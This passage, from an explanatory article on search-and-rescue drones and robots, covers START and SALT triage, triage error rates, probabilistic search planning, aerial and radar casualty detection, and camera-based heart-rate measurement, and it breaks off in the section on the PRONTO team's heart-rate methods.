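# Autonomous Prioritization in Search and Rescue Robotics and Drone Triage

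## Triage and what search robots are asked to decide

Autonomous prioritisation in search and rescue uses drones, ground robots and their software to work out who needs help first after a disaster, accident or attack. The ground robots move on wheels, tracks or legs, and both they and the drones can carry cameras, radar and microphones to places that responders cannot yet reach safely. Newer systems also estimate whether a person they find is breathing, bleeding or awake. The best-known test of that ability is the DARPA Triage Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency ran from 2024 to November 2026. The machines' priorities come from emergency medicine, where responders have long sorted casualties by hand.

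Triage means sorting casualties by how urgently each needs treatment or evacuation when there is not enough help for all at once. It is usually needed in a mass-casualty incident, where more people are injured than the responders present can treat. An ambulance crew normally does everything it can for one patient. In a mass-casualty incident, the aim shifts to the best outcome for the greatest number, according to *Mass Casualty Triage* (2008), the paper that proposed one of the main US methods. This can mean leaving someone the crew would normally try to resuscitate. The right decision also depends on the help available, such as whether there are four ambulances for thirty victims or sixteen.

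### START and SALT

The most widely used method is START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which a fire department and a hospital in Newport Beach, California, introduced in 1983. The responder makes a few checks in a fixed order and stops at the first one that settles the priority category, the class that decides how soon a casualty gets help. The flowchart in Bhalla, Frey and colleagues (2015), *Simple Triage Algorithm and Rapid Treatment and Sort, Assess, Lifesaving, Interventions, Treatment*, runs as follows:

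1. Anyone who can walk is minor (green).
2. If a casualty is not breathing, the responder repositions the head to open the airway. A casualty who still does not breathe is dead (black). One who starts to breathe is immediate (red).
3. A casualty who takes more than 30 breaths a minute is immediate.
4. A casualty with no pulse at the wrist is immediate, and the responder controls any bleeding. Some versions use capillary refill instead: the responder presses on the skin and counts how long the colour takes to return, with two seconds as the limit.
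5. A casualty who cannot follow a simple command is immediate. One who can is delayed (yellow).

Each colour is a forecast of how a casualty will fare over time. In the US health department's *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, red means the casualty needs medical attention within minutes, or an hour at most, to survive. Yellow covers serious and possibly life-threatening injuries that are not expected to get much worse over several hours. Green casualties are unlikely to deteriorate over days. Black includes people who are still alive but unlikely to survive, given their injuries or the care available.

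Turning these rules into software exposes gaps that a paramedic fills without noticing. For example, START's flowchart has no branch for exactly 30 breaths a minute (Bhalla and colleagues grouped these patients with those breathing faster). The circulation check is a bigger problem for a drone, because both versions require touching the casualty.

START's best-known weakness is its first check, which is whether a person can walk. Someone who can walk despite a gunshot wound to the chest gets a green tag, as a paramedic points out in Mayo Clinic's *Mass casualty triage guidelines revised* (2021). SALT (Sort, Assess, Lifesaving interventions, Treatment/Transport) deals with this by using walking only to set the order in which responders examine people. A committee with funding from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention built SALT from nine existing systems after concluding that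 the evidence validated none of them.

Responders using SALT begin by shouting for people who can walk to go to a named spot and for those who cannot to wave. They then go first to people who lie still or have an obvious threat to life such as heavy bleeding, then to those who waved or moved with purpose, and last to those who walked. They start each casualty's care with any life-saving intervention that takes little time, meaning an urgent treatment without which the person is likely to die. These interventions are stopping major bleeding, opening the airway (with two rescue breaths for a child), releasing trapped air from the chest and injecting an antidote.

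The responder chooses a category only after that. Sacramento County EMS's *SALT* (2024), a protocol that took effect in May 2026, gives the current wording. A casualty who does not breathe once the airway is open is classed as dead (black). For everyone else, the responder checks four things: whether the person obeys commands or moves with purpose, has a pulse in a limb, breathes without distress, and has no uncontrolled major bleeding. If all four hold, the casualty is minimal (green, START's "minor") when the injuries are minor and delayed (yellow) when they are not. If any one fails, the casualty is immediate (red) when survival is likely with the resources available and expectant (grey) when it is not. When more ambulances arrive during the incident, responders should go back to the grey casualties and may move them to red.

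### Undertriage and overtriage

Undertriage is placing a severely injured casualty in too low a priority category. Overtriage is placing a lightly injured casualty in too high a one. Both are usually given as rates, and authors calculate those rates in different ways. Take an invented incident with 20 casualties:

| Correct category | Tagged red | Tagged yellow | Tagged green | Tagged black | Total |
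|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate (red) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Delayed (yellow) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Minor (green) | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Dead or expected to die (black) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 20 |

Responders tagged 14 of the 20 casualties correctly (70%). They gave two too low a priority (10% undertriage) and four too high a priority (20% overtriage). For the red category alone, the same results give 25% undertriage, because responders missed one of the four people who needed immediate care, and 40% overtriage, because two of the five red tags were wrong. A published rate therefore means little unless the reader knows its denominator.

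A wrong black tag doesn't fit well under either heading. Black ranks as more severe than red, but a living person tagged black gets no help, so this is the worst possible error.

Undertriage harms the mistagged casualty, who waits while treatable bleeding or a blocked airway gets worse, whereas overtriage harms other casualties by filling ambulances and trauma bays with people who could have waited. Hirshberg, Scott and colleagues (2005) estimated the effect of overtriage using a computer model of a hospital in *How does casualty load affect trauma care in urban bombing incidents?* With its immediately available staff and rooms, the hospital could handle 4.6 critical patients an hour. This fell to 3.8 at 50% overtriage and 2.7 at 75%.

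The evidence that overtriage kills people is less certain than the triage literature often implies. The usual source is Frykberg and Tepas (1988), *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut*, a review of 220 bombings with 3,357 casualties. On average, 59% of the survivors whom responders evacuated or hospitals admitted were not critically injured, and across the major bombings the death rate among the critically injured rose with that share (r² = 0.845). This is a correlation across incidents that differed in many other ways. In a later simulation, *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2007), higher overtriage was associated with more deaths in some scenarios and fewer in others, depending on why it had risen. The number of critical patients per staffed treatment place mattered more in every scenario. That ratio seems the better guide for setting the threshold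 at which software labels a casualty red, because a cautious threshold does little harm unless trauma bays are scarce.

### How accurate responders are

People make these errors often, so a machine's error rate should be compared with a human one. The broadest summary is *METASTART* (Franc, Kirkland and colleagues, 2021), which covers 32 studies of START, most of them simulations. Accuracy in individual studies ranged from 27% to 99%. Pooled accuracy was 87% for green, 85% for black, 80% for red and 66% for yellow.

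Four exercises give a closer look:

- Carenzo, Gamberini and colleagues (2024), in *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time*, analysed 13 full-scale exercises with role-players, volunteers with make-up wounds who act as casualties. Each wore a card with the vital signs that START requires, so following the flowchart should have given nearly perfect results. Responders still got about one in six wrong. Overtriage was more common when the card showed a fast heart rate, which START does not use, and the researchers suspect that clinicians were adding their own judgement to the rules.
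- In *The Ten Second Triage Tool*, a 2026 British field test, ambulance, police and fire crews worked through scenes of 37 casualties without knowing the total. Crews using the new tool overlooked one casualty in 259. Crews using an existing one overlooked three in 111.
- Kman, Way and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Performance*, put 282 paramedics, technicians, doctors in training and medical students through a virtual subway bombing with 11 patients. They tagged only half of the delayed patients correctly. A further 3.5% of tags were critical errors, mostly living patients marked dead or expectant.
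- Hartman, Daines and colleagues (2020), in *Sort, Assess, Life-Saving Intervention, Triage With Drone Assistance in Mass Casualty Simulation*, tested 44 conference attendees, most without medical training, after a 15-minute lecture on SALT.

Data from real incidents are scarce. Kahn, Schultz and Miller (2009), in *Does START triage work?*, traced 148 passengers from a 2002 train collision in California through 14 hospitals and compared each field tag with the care the patient turned out to need. Paramedics had tagged 22 people red, but only two of them met the criteria for red. At least seven people got yellow or red tags although the records describe them as walking at the scene, so some of the error came from crews departing from START rather than from START itself. The researchers could not tell from the records how much of the remaining error came from each. Bhalla and colleagues avoided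 the effect of crew error by applying the START and SALT flowcharts on paper to the records of 100 trauma patients. They counted as truly red anyone who had surgery, a transfusion or a similar procedure within 12 hours. START identified four of these 29 patients, and SALT identified six.

| Study | Setting | Correct | Overtriage | Undertriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franc and colleagues | START, pooled studies, mostly simulated | 73% | 14% | 10% |
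| Carenzo and colleagues | START, 1,090 simulated casualties | 84% | 13% | 4% |
| *The Ten Second Triage Tool* | New tool, 259 simulated casualties | 80% | 13% | 6% |
| Kman and colleagues | SALT, virtual reality | 76% | 10% | 9% |
| Hartman and colleagues | SALT, novices, role-players and mannequins | 52% | 16% | 31% |
| Kahn and colleagues | START, real train crash | 45% | 53% | 2% |
| Bhalla and colleagues | START on paper, real patients | 55% | 12% | 33% |
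| Bhalla and colleagues | SALT on paper, real patients | 65% | 5% | 30% |

Exercises and studies of real patients define a correct answer differently, so the drop from around 80% to around 50% does not show that responders perform worse under pressure. In an exercise, the correct answer is usually the category that the organisers gave the casualty in advance. In the last three rows, it is what happened to the patient in hospital, which no one can reliably predict from breathing, pulse and response to a spoken command. Results also depend heavily on which outcome is chosen. *Mass Casualty Triage* cites an analysis of 1,144 trauma patients in which START caught 85% of the critically injured, compared with the four in 29 that Bhalla and colleagues found using a much wider definition of who needed immediate care. The profession has no agreed test of a correct triage decision. A robot that scores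 80% on role-players has matched trained crews in a drill, but its score on real injuries could be far lower, as theirs was.

### From finding a casualty to ranking one

Prioritisation in a rescue involves at least three decisions: which area to search first, which casualty to reach first, and whom to evacuate first. People often speak of these as if they were one decision.

A team choosing an area to search has no patient to assess yet, so the choice depends on the chance that someone is alive there and how long the search would take. Triage statistics mostly leave out mistakes made at this stage, because a person nobody finds doesn't get a triage tag.

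The casualties whom responders should reach first may not be the ones to evacuate first. Under SALT, a woman who is bleeding heavily from the leg but is awake and breathing normally is among the first to reach. Once a tourniquet has stopped the bleeding, she passes all four checks and becomes yellow, so others go to hospital before her. A man who lies still is also among the first to reach, but if he is dead he needs no ambulance. Kman and colleagues scored order separately from category, and only 19% of their participants saw all 11 patients in the order that an expert panel thought best.

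Evacuation depends on vehicles and hospitals as well as injuries. At the California crash, the red patients reached hospital after a median of 1.29 hours, about an hour before everyone else, so the tags did some good despite their inaccuracy. Yellow and green patients arrived at about the same time, perhaps because nearly all the green patients left together in two large buses. Neither START nor SALT ranks people within a colour, so the paramedics had no rule for which of the 22 red patients should go first. *Mass Casualty Triage* expressly leaves that question open.

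A robotic system must complete several steps before it can help with triage. It searches an area, detects a possible casualty, records the position and checks whether it has already counted that person. It then uses stand-off sensing (cameras, radar or microphones that work without touching the casualty) to measure what it can of movement, breathing, heart rate, visible blood and response to a voice from a loudspeaker. Software uses these measurements, some of them missing or wrong, to estimate the person's condition, assign a priority category and place the casualty in an order that responders can use. Errors accumulate across these steps. If a system finds 90% of casualties and puts 80% of those in the right category, it has correctly sorted only 72% of the casualties at the scene. An accuracy figure that covers only detected casualties would be 80%, because it leaves out the people the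 system missed.

How the ranking is used depends on how much autonomy the machine has. At the low end, it relays video and measurements, and a responder picks the category. With more autonomy, it proposes a category or a ranked list that a responder can accept or change. Beyond that, it may act unless someone stops it, or act without any human involvement, for example by dropping a tourniquet beside the casualty it ranks highest. DARPA's programme, described in *Transforming Combat Casualty Care*, is on the advisory side, with drones and robots identifying casualties for "urgent hands-on evaluation by medical personnel". Designers also reserve some judgements for people. Under the drone triage rules in *Development of the Aerial Remote Triage System using drones in mass casualty* (Álvarez-García, Cámara-Anguita and colleagues, 2021), only responders on the ground can declare anyone dead.

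Advising and acting are hard to separate, because a drone that only advises medics may still choose which casualty to fly to next and how long to hover there. If it bases that choice on its own early ranking, it spends less time observing a person it wrongly ranked low, and so collects less of the evidence that could have corrected the mistake.

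## Choosing where to search and finding casualties

Before a drone can rank casualties, it has to fly over the right ground, and its software has to detect the people there. Search planners give each of these steps a probability. The *probability of area* is the chance that the missing person is in a given area. The *probability of detection* is the chance that a search of that area would find the person if they were there. Their product is the *probability of success*, the chance that searching the area will find the person.

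Suppose a missing person is in area A with probability 0.6 and in area B with probability 0.4, and one pass by a drone has a 0.5 chance of detecting someone who is there. Searching A has a 0.30 chance of success and searching B a 0.20 chance, so the team sends the drone to A. It finds nobody. Either the drone missed the person in A (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30) or the person is in B (0.40). Bayes' rule rescales these two possibilities so that they add up to one:

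P(person in A, after a failed search of A) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40) = 0.43

The probability for area B rises to 0.57 although nobody has looked there, so the drone should search B next. If it finds nobody there either, the probabilities return to 0.6 and 0.4, and the drone should search A again. A failed search lowers an area's priority but doesn't rule the area out. The best order also depends on search time. If A took an hour and B took 20 minutes, B would be the better first choice, because it offers a 1% chance of success per minute against 0.5% for A.

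The same arithmetic works for a mass-casualty incident if planners replace the probability of area with the expected number of casualties in each area.

### Where the probabilities come from

For a lost hiker, the probability map usually starts at the place where someone last saw them. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2025) builds such a map by multiplying two scores for each grid cell. The first, reachability, is based on the shortest walking time from the last known point to the cell, which software computes using speeds that depend on terrain, slope, water, weather and the person's age and fitness. Cells that the person could have reached in the time elapsed score highly, and the score falls off smoothly beyond them. A river can therefore lower the probability of everything behind it. The second,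 affinity, reflects how strongly features such as roads, trails, shorelines and buildings tend to attract a lost person with that profile, so a trail raises the probability along its length.

The map changes during the search. Searching an area without finding the person lowers its probability, and a clue such as a dropped mitten raises the probability around it. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues also had an OpenAI language model interpret photographs of clues and propose where to search next. In tests on ten written scenarios, it classified the relevance of 57 out of 60 clues correctly, though it did not identify why campfire smoke mattered. They then used the map to check the model's proposals. When a clue lay far from the person's likely location on the map, the check rejected 44% of the resulting plans. It approved more once the software had added the clue to the map, but this makes the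 check less independent, because a misleading clue then affects both the plan and the map used to check it.

Disaster searches need other evidence. For a flood search in São Paulo, *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers* (Dantas, Shiguemori and Chaves, 2026) weighted each cell by the city's flood-risk zones. At sea, the person drifts, so planners need to model how the whole probability map moves. *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (2026) applies this approach to people who fall overboard, and its route planner covered the likely area sooner when it accounted for the probability at each position.

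### From a map to a route

A drone that visited cells in order of probability would use up its battery flying back and forth, so Dantas and colleagues plan a route for each drone as an ordered list of cells. Their software either covers as much total probability as possible within a time limit or finds the shortest flight that covers a required amount. It runs several optimisation methods in parallel, passes the best routes between them, and returns a plan within two minutes.

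In simulations, drones that planned whole routes found 56% of victims, while drones that followed a simpler rule, always picking the cell with the most probability per unit of time, found 49%. Replanning during the flight brought no measurable benefit over a fixed route, which found 59%. Each new plan used computing time that could have gone into a better route. With only ten paired runs, this is weak evidence against replanning in general.

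Errors in the map mattered more. In another set of simulations, the planner found 52% of victims with an exact map, 41% with a map containing large random errors, 38% with no map, and 20% with a strongly biased map. A map with random errors still marks some of the promising areas correctly, but a consistent error sends every drone to the wrong place. Emergency calls could easily produce this kind of bias, since they come from people who are conscious and have a working phone.

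The planner also makes two optimistic assumptions. It lowers a cell's probability to nearly zero after one visit without a find, as if the detector almost never missed anyone. It also counts a second visit to a cell in the same plan as adding as much probability as the first, although in the example of areas A and B a second pass would be worth half as much.

Total probability is also an odd goal when someone may be bleeding, because a find after five minutes counts the same as one after fifty. *A^SAR* (2025) describes a planner that minimises the expected time to detection instead. Its developers dropped a manikin into Lake Ontario, let it drift for an hour, and predicted its position with a drift model. A fixed-wing drone following the planned route found it in 150 seconds, within 20% of the forecast time. This was a single trial with one target, but few planners have had even that much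 testing outside simulation.

### When the assumed detection chance is wrong

A drone that films continuously takes many short looks at the ground instead of one pass. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues, 2025) adds up the chance of detection at a point while the camera can see it and calls the total *coverage*, c. The probability that an undetected person is still there falls from its starting value, m₀, to m₀ × e^(−c). A coverage of 0.7 halves it and a coverage of 1.4 quarters it. The software treats the remaining probability as a source of heat, calculates how that heat would spread over the search area, and steers the drone towards the warmer side.

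The formula treats each look as an independent chance of detection, which is wrong for a person under a solid roof. The roof hides them on every pass, yet the calculated probability that they are there keeps falling.

The formula also needs a realistic detection chance. Dumenčić and colleagues took theirs from flights over 28 people on Učka mountain in Croatia in July 2024, which they used to train a YOLOv8 detector (YOLO is a widely used family of programs that draw boxes around objects in images). That October, drones searched for 78 volunteers spread out over the mountain on a treasure hunt. The table gives *recall*, the share of people in the images that the detector found. It omits a third mission, which recorded too few people to be useful.

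| Ground covered by one pixel | July flights | October, mission 1 | October, mission 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.5 cm | 98% | 100% | – |
| 1.5–2.0 cm | 96% | 71% | 51% |
| 2.0–2.5 cm | 95% | 68% | 37% |
| 2.5–3.0 cm | 90% | 80% | – |
| 3.0–3.5 cm | 88% | 37% | – |

The July group had mostly walked together along one path, so the detector had learned from a narrow set of backgrounds. In October there were more people, more varied surroundings, a new camera and fog.

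An error this large would change a search. With a detection chance of 95%, one failed search would cut area A's probability from 0.60 to 0.07, and the team would leave. With a chance of 37%, it should fall only to 0.49. The real gap is probably smaller, because recall here counts each appearance in a photograph separately, and a drone may photograph the same person several times. Dumenčić and colleagues are also more positive about the result. On the first October flight, the only one with usable data on individuals, the number of people found grew over time much as the planner predicted.

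### How the PRONTO system locates casualties

A ground robot needs a position to drive to as well as a detection. The University of Pennsylvania's PRONTO team built its system for the DARPA Triage Challenge, which requires teams to find and locate casualties as well as assess them. Hughes, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models*, describe the steps:

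1. A quadcopter films the scene from above, with a colour camera by day and a thermal camera at night. Each camera has its own YOLOv8 detector. The team trained the colour detector on footage from its own drone, and the thermal detector on public datasets as well.
2. For each detection, software draws a line from the camera through the centre of the box, using the drone's GPS position and the camera's measured tilt. The casualty's position is the point where this line meets the ground, which the software treats as a flat plane.
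3. If the position is within 2 m of the centre of an existing group of detections, the software adds it to that group. Otherwise, it creates a new casualty number. Detections near the middle of the image, where projection errors are smaller, count for more when the software updates the group's centre.
4. The drone sends the ground robots a map with the casualty numbers and a cropped picture of each person.
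5. When a robot arrives, it outlines the casualty in its own camera image and measures the distance with lidar, a laser scanner. If the resulting position is within 2 m of one on the drone's map, the robot keeps that casualty number. If not, it creates a new one.

The 2 m rule can fail in both directions. From a height of 50 m, an error of two degrees in the measured tilt moves a point seen 30 degrees off the vertical by about 2.4 m, which is enough to give one person two numbers. The software also assumes flat ground, so someone lying on a 4 m heap of rubble, seen at the same angle, appears 2.3 m further away than they are. A duplicate sends a robot on a wasted trip and makes the incident look bigger. It could also put the same person on the list twice with different priority categories.

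Merging two casualties into one record is worse. Casualties lying side by side are often less than 2 m apart, so the second one may never get a number. The ground robot can't easily correct this, because its own matching rule gives the same number to anyone within 2 m of the mapped position. One record could then combine one casualty's breathing rate with another's wounds, and medics would see the two people as a single patient.

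A smaller radius would cause fewer merges but more duplicates, which seems preferable because a merge can hide a living person. Software could also keep two detections from the same video frame separate, since they are usually two people, but Hughes and colleagues describe no such rule. They also don't report a detection rate or position error for this part of the system, so it's unclear how often either mistake happened.

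### How often detectors find people from the air

A detector reports a person only when its confidence passes a set threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more people but produces more false alarms, so recall means little without the false-alarm rate. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, measured both on two public datasets, HIT-UAV (2,898 thermal images containing 12,312 labelled people) and HERIDAL (photographs from mountain search exercises). They tested each detector only on recordings or places not used in its training, because a search drone flies over ground its detector was not trained on.

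The best detector in the thermal test was YOLO11n, a small program meant for computers with limited processing power. It found 54.5% of people, with 0.14 false alarms per image. In the mountain photographs it found 45.1%, with 0.87 false alarms per image. When a second program on the ground re-examined the 16 most promising spots in each photograph, the share of people found rose to 53.7%. At two images a second, the combined system would still produce about 77 false alarms a minute, although many of them can come from the same rock.

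These figures are well below many published ones, partly because of how researchers divide their data. In the copy of HERIDAL that Venkat and Anjali used, 66 of the 103 test images were exact duplicates of training images. On HIT-UAV, another of their detectors found 33% of people with the dataset's standard division and 12% when they didn't split any recording between training and testing. Datasets can help by covering more conditions. *WiSARD* (2023) pairs colour and thermal images of wilderness in different seasons and at different times of day, because the same place can look very different over a year.

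The same weakness appeared in a real search. Manzini and Murphy (2023), in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, analysed 18,759 images from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker who went missing in Japan. The detector used in the search had, according to Venkat and Anjali, found 84% of people in the HERIDAL dataset. In this search, however, it gave the searchers no useful lead. It missed members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

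#### Altitude and movement

Flying higher covers more ground but leaves fewer pixels per person. Venkat and Anjali filmed someone in red walking along a bright gravel trail and recorded how often the walker was among the detector's 16 best guesses:

| Height | Images | Whole image, shrunk | Image cut into 24 full-resolution tiles | Detector without aerial training, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
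| 117.5 m | 109 | 1.8% | 91.7% | 15.6% |
| 89.2 m | 8 | 37.5% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 60.3 m | 26 | 23.1% | 50.0% | 17.9% |
| 9.3 m | 52 | 69.2% | 3.8% | 88.5% |

Shrinking the image saves computing time but erases anyone who covers only a few pixels from it. Cutting the image into tiles keeps the detail, but it takes 24 times as much computation and fails when the drone is close to the ground. No single setting worked at every height, so a drone may need to change its detector settings as it descends.

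They also filmed a motionless person in ordinary clothes, lying in the open at 117 m, sitting by a tree at 90 m, and half under the canopy at 60 m. The person was among the best 16 guesses in at most 7.5% of images. A bright vest raised the best figures to 100% at 90 m and 95% at 60 m, but only to 33% at 117 m. The footage covers one site and one or two people, and height, pose and tree cover all changed together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Still, casualties rarely wear bright vests, and the worst injured often don't move.

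#### Trees, darkness and smoke

Ordinary detection programs work very poorly in dense forest. In April 2025, a research aircraft photographed a German forest from about 300 m during the hunt for a murder suspect. Amala Arokia Nathan, Gessner and colleagues (2026), in *An aerial color image anomaly dataset for search missions*, tested several programs on the images. Programs that used simple statistics to find unusual colours flagged nearly every object that human volunteers had marked, but fewer than 1 in 130 of the pixels they flagged belonged to a marked object. Machine-learning versions missed more than 70% of the objects, and at most 3.5% of the pixels they flagged were correct. A YOLOv12 detector trained on the same images failed, with an average confidence of 0.016%.

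The volunteers did better, but they didn't find the suspect either. Police checked 238 of their finds on the ground without success. Months later, his body turned up in a field about 200 m beyond the end of the flight plan, after heavy rain had washed it out of an underground water pipe where he had sheltered. Finding him in the pipe would have required both a different search area and a sensor other than a camera.

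Thermal cameras detect people under trees better when software combines many images. In airborne optical sectioning, a drone takes thermal pictures from many positions, and software aligns them to the forest floor. A person on the ground appears in the same place in each picture, while the leaves above shift and blur away. Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber first tested this with 20 people lying in a dense broadleaf forest (*Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning*, 2020). Venkat and Anjali report that a later autonomous version found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert.

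That is far better than colour cameras have achieved in forest, but the method is slow. The drone flew at about 35 m and 1 m/s, and eight flights covered about 6 hectares. The German police were searching 60 square kilometres, which would take around 8,000 such flights. The method therefore makes sense only after a probability map has narrowed the search to a few promising patches. It also works only if people stay still and are warmer than their surroundings.

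Darkness is a smaller obstacle than tree cover because thermal cameras need no light. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) notes that people often stand out particularly well in shade or low light. They are harder to detect on sun-heated ground, because a body may be no warmer than the concrete around it.

Researchers warn about smoke but have published few measurements of its effects. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a review, lists smoke, damaged buildings and tree cover among the things that can hide the ground from a drone. It also describes a planner that chooses slanted camera angles to see beneath the canopy. In field trials, the planner improved the view of hidden objects, but nobody has reported using it in a search for real disaster victims.

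### Finding people under rubble

Radar can sometimes find a person who is completely buried, which no camera can do. Ultra-wideband radar sends out very short radio pulses, some of which pass through a wall and bounce off whoever is behind it. Breathing moves the chest back and forth, so the echo from the person's distance keeps changing while the echoes from the wall stay the same.

Michalopoulos, Paliodimos and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset for Victim Detection in Search-and-Rescue Operations*, mounted such a radar on a small ground robot. The robot stopped at 11 points along a 27 cm thick wall while volunteers lay 1 or 2 m behind it, facing in different directions. A neural network used about 25 seconds of signal to detect whether anyone was there. Its accuracy, averaged over occupied and empty recordings, was 80% for people whose data was not used in training. It missed more people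 when the radar was level with the head instead of the torso, since a head reflects less of the signal.

A simpler calculation, which found the distance at which the echo varied most, located people with an average error of 0.49 m. Distance estimates were less reliable at an angle, because the pulse then travels through more of the wall. In a side test, the radar measured 2.10 m to a target 1.86 m away.

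The test conditions were probably easier than those of a real search. The wall was intact and dry, the laboratory was quiet, only six volunteers took part, and the robot stood still for three minutes at every point. A collapsed building contains layers of broken concrete and steel at all angles, and other people moving nearby change the echoes.

Radar on a drone could reach places that a robot can't drive to, but the drone's movement interferes with the signal. Jing, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Remote Life Sensing for Search and Rescue*, developed signal processing to separate a survivor's breathing and heartbeat from this interference. According to *PDSR* (2024), radar that transmits continuously at a changing frequency can pick up tiny movements but needs a very stable mount. Ultra-wideband radar copes better with vibration but needs larger movements to detect someone. A hovering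 drone shakes and a badly injured person may breathe shallowly, so neither type is well suited to finding badly injured people from a drone. *PDSR* proposes searching in two phases, first for visible people and then, using radar on low-flying drones, for those under debris.

Drones can also use microphones to find casualties. *LocaGen* (2025) describes a system that estimates the direction and distance of a sound, so that an operator knows where to look for someone calling for help. It works only in two dimensions, so it gives no height. This is a serious limitation in a collapsed building, where rescuers need to know how deep to dig. The system also can't find anyone who is unconscious.

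### Who is missing from the list

Every later step in robotic triage covers only the people the drones and robots have found, so a missed casualty gets no priority.

The invented incident used earlier has 20 casualties: ten minor, five delayed, four immediate, and one dead or expected to die. Suppose the drones find nine of the ten people with minor injuries, who are walking about, and five of the other ten, including two of the four who need immediate care. Even if the software puts all 14 in the right category, for 100% accuracy and no undertriage, the drones have still missed half of the people who need immediate care.

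Detectors are likely to miss severely injured people more often than lightly injured ones. Movement, visible skin or clothing, body heat, breathing and a voice all make a person easier to find, and severe injury tends to remove several of these signs. Under SALT, responders go first to casualties who lie still, the group that Venkat and Anjali's detectors almost never found. Detectors are also more likely to miss people who are in dull clothes, covered in dust, under trees or debris, or close to another casualty. Nobody has yet measured how much more often detectors miss severely injured people than lightly injured ones at the same scene. A test with role-players could easily measure this by reporting detection rates for each priority category.

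Until such figures exist, responders can at least estimate how many casualties are not on the list. If a drone typically detects 70% of casualties and has found 14, there are probably about 20 at the scene, so about six have not been found. A team that assumed a benchmark recall of 95% would expect to have missed only one, and might call off the search too early.

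## Measuring heart rate and breathing from a distance

After finding a casualty, a robot has to determine whether the person is breathing and has a pulse. START's circulation check requires touch, so robot designers usually measure heart rate instead, although START doesn't use it.

Heart rate and breathing rate are easy to measure without contact when a healthy person sits still in good light. Developers interviewed for Tech Briefs' *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions* call this "very very difficult" in the field, partly because most ready-made programs were trained on clean recordings.

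### Heart rate from skin colour

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin, which then absorbs slightly more light, especially green light. Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) estimates heart rate from this colour change, which is too small for people to see. It takes five steps:

1. *Find skin.* Software usually locates the face and picks patches on the forehead and cheeks.
2. *Average the colours.* In every frame, it averages the red, green and blue values of the pixels in each patch. A single pixel is too noisy to show a pulse, but much of the noise cancels out over thousands of them. This gives three curves over time.
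3. *Combine the channels.* A common method is CHROM, which Gerard de Haan and Vincent Jeanne published in 2013. It divides each curve by its own average, giving Rₙ, Gₙ and Bₙ, and calculates X = 3Rₙ − 2Gₙ and Y = 1.5Rₙ + Gₙ − 1.5Bₙ.
4. *Filter.* The software removes changes too slow or too fast to be a heartbeat, which leaves X_f and Y_f. The pulse signal is S = X_f − αY_f, where α is the standard deviation of X_f divided by that of Y_f.
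5. *Read off the dominant frequency.* A Fourier transform splits S into its component frequencies. The strongest one, in cycles per second, multiplied by 60, is the heart rate.

The formulas cancel changes in brightness. If a swaying branch dims the light on a face by 2% about once a second, all three curves fall by 2%, and so do X and Y. When such changes dominate the recording, α is close to 1 and the subtraction removes nearly all of them. A heartbeat affects the colours unequally. If it lowers red by 0.1%, green by 0.3% and blue by 0.2%, X rises by 0.3% while Y falls by 0.15%, so the subtraction adds the two changes together.

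This works only if the light keeps its colour. A blue emergency light mainly changes the blue channel, which is part of Y but not of X. If it flashes once or twice a second, it can leave a false rhythm as strong as the pulse.

Short recordings also limit precision. The frequencies measured from a 10-second clip are 6 beats a minute apart, and those from a 30-second clip are 2 beats a minute apart. Software can interpolate between them, but it can't reliably separate a heartbeat from another rhythm closer to it than that spacing.

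### The 2023 drone study

Mösch, Barz and colleagues (2023) describe *For Heart Rate Assessments from Drone Footage in Disaster Scenarios* as the first detailed study of rPPG from a drone for mass-casualty incidents. They filmed 18 healthy, seated volunteers from a hovering drone 5 m away, recording each person twice for 30 seconds. Six volunteers exercised hard beforehand to raise their heart rates and six breathed slowly to lower them. A patient monitor recorded their true heart rates.

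Filming from a drone caused problems that a tripod would have avoided. The camera's automatic exposure left faces too dark or too bright, so the researchers wrote software that set the exposure for the face alone. To correct for movement, they recorded the drone's position and speed, the camera's angle, and the colour of the eyes and nostrils, whose colour changes with the light but not with the pulse. The software then subtracted the part of the skin signal that varied with these measurements. The team also saved uncompressed video, because ordinary compression can damage such a faint signal. A drone that streams compressed video to a base station for analysis may therefore lose the pulse signal.

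The wind that day blew at about 14 m/s and pushed the drone up to 80 cm out of position. Twelve of the 36 recordings were unusable, six because the face was out of the picture for too long and six because it was overexposed. For the rest, the root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 14.3 beats a minute. The 95% limits of agreement, the range that should contain about 95% of the differences between two methods, ran from −28.5 to 27.5 beats a minute. A true heart rate of 100 could therefore be measured as anything from about 72 to 128. The error fell to 11.4 beats a minute when the face stayed in view and the exposure was right, and rose to 19.3 when the face didn't stay in view and the exposure was wrong.

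The weather was bad, but these subjects were easier to assess because they had clean skin, faced the camera and sat in a spot that the team had measured in advance. The software can't assess anyone who faces away from the drone.

### PRONTO's three heart-rate methods

Hughes and colleagues tried three ways of measuring heart rate for PRONTO's ground robots. Volunteers wore a chest belt that recorded the true rate while they moved about, covered their chests with their arms, and lay, sat or stood at different angles to the sensors. The team describes the results in words and gives no error figures:

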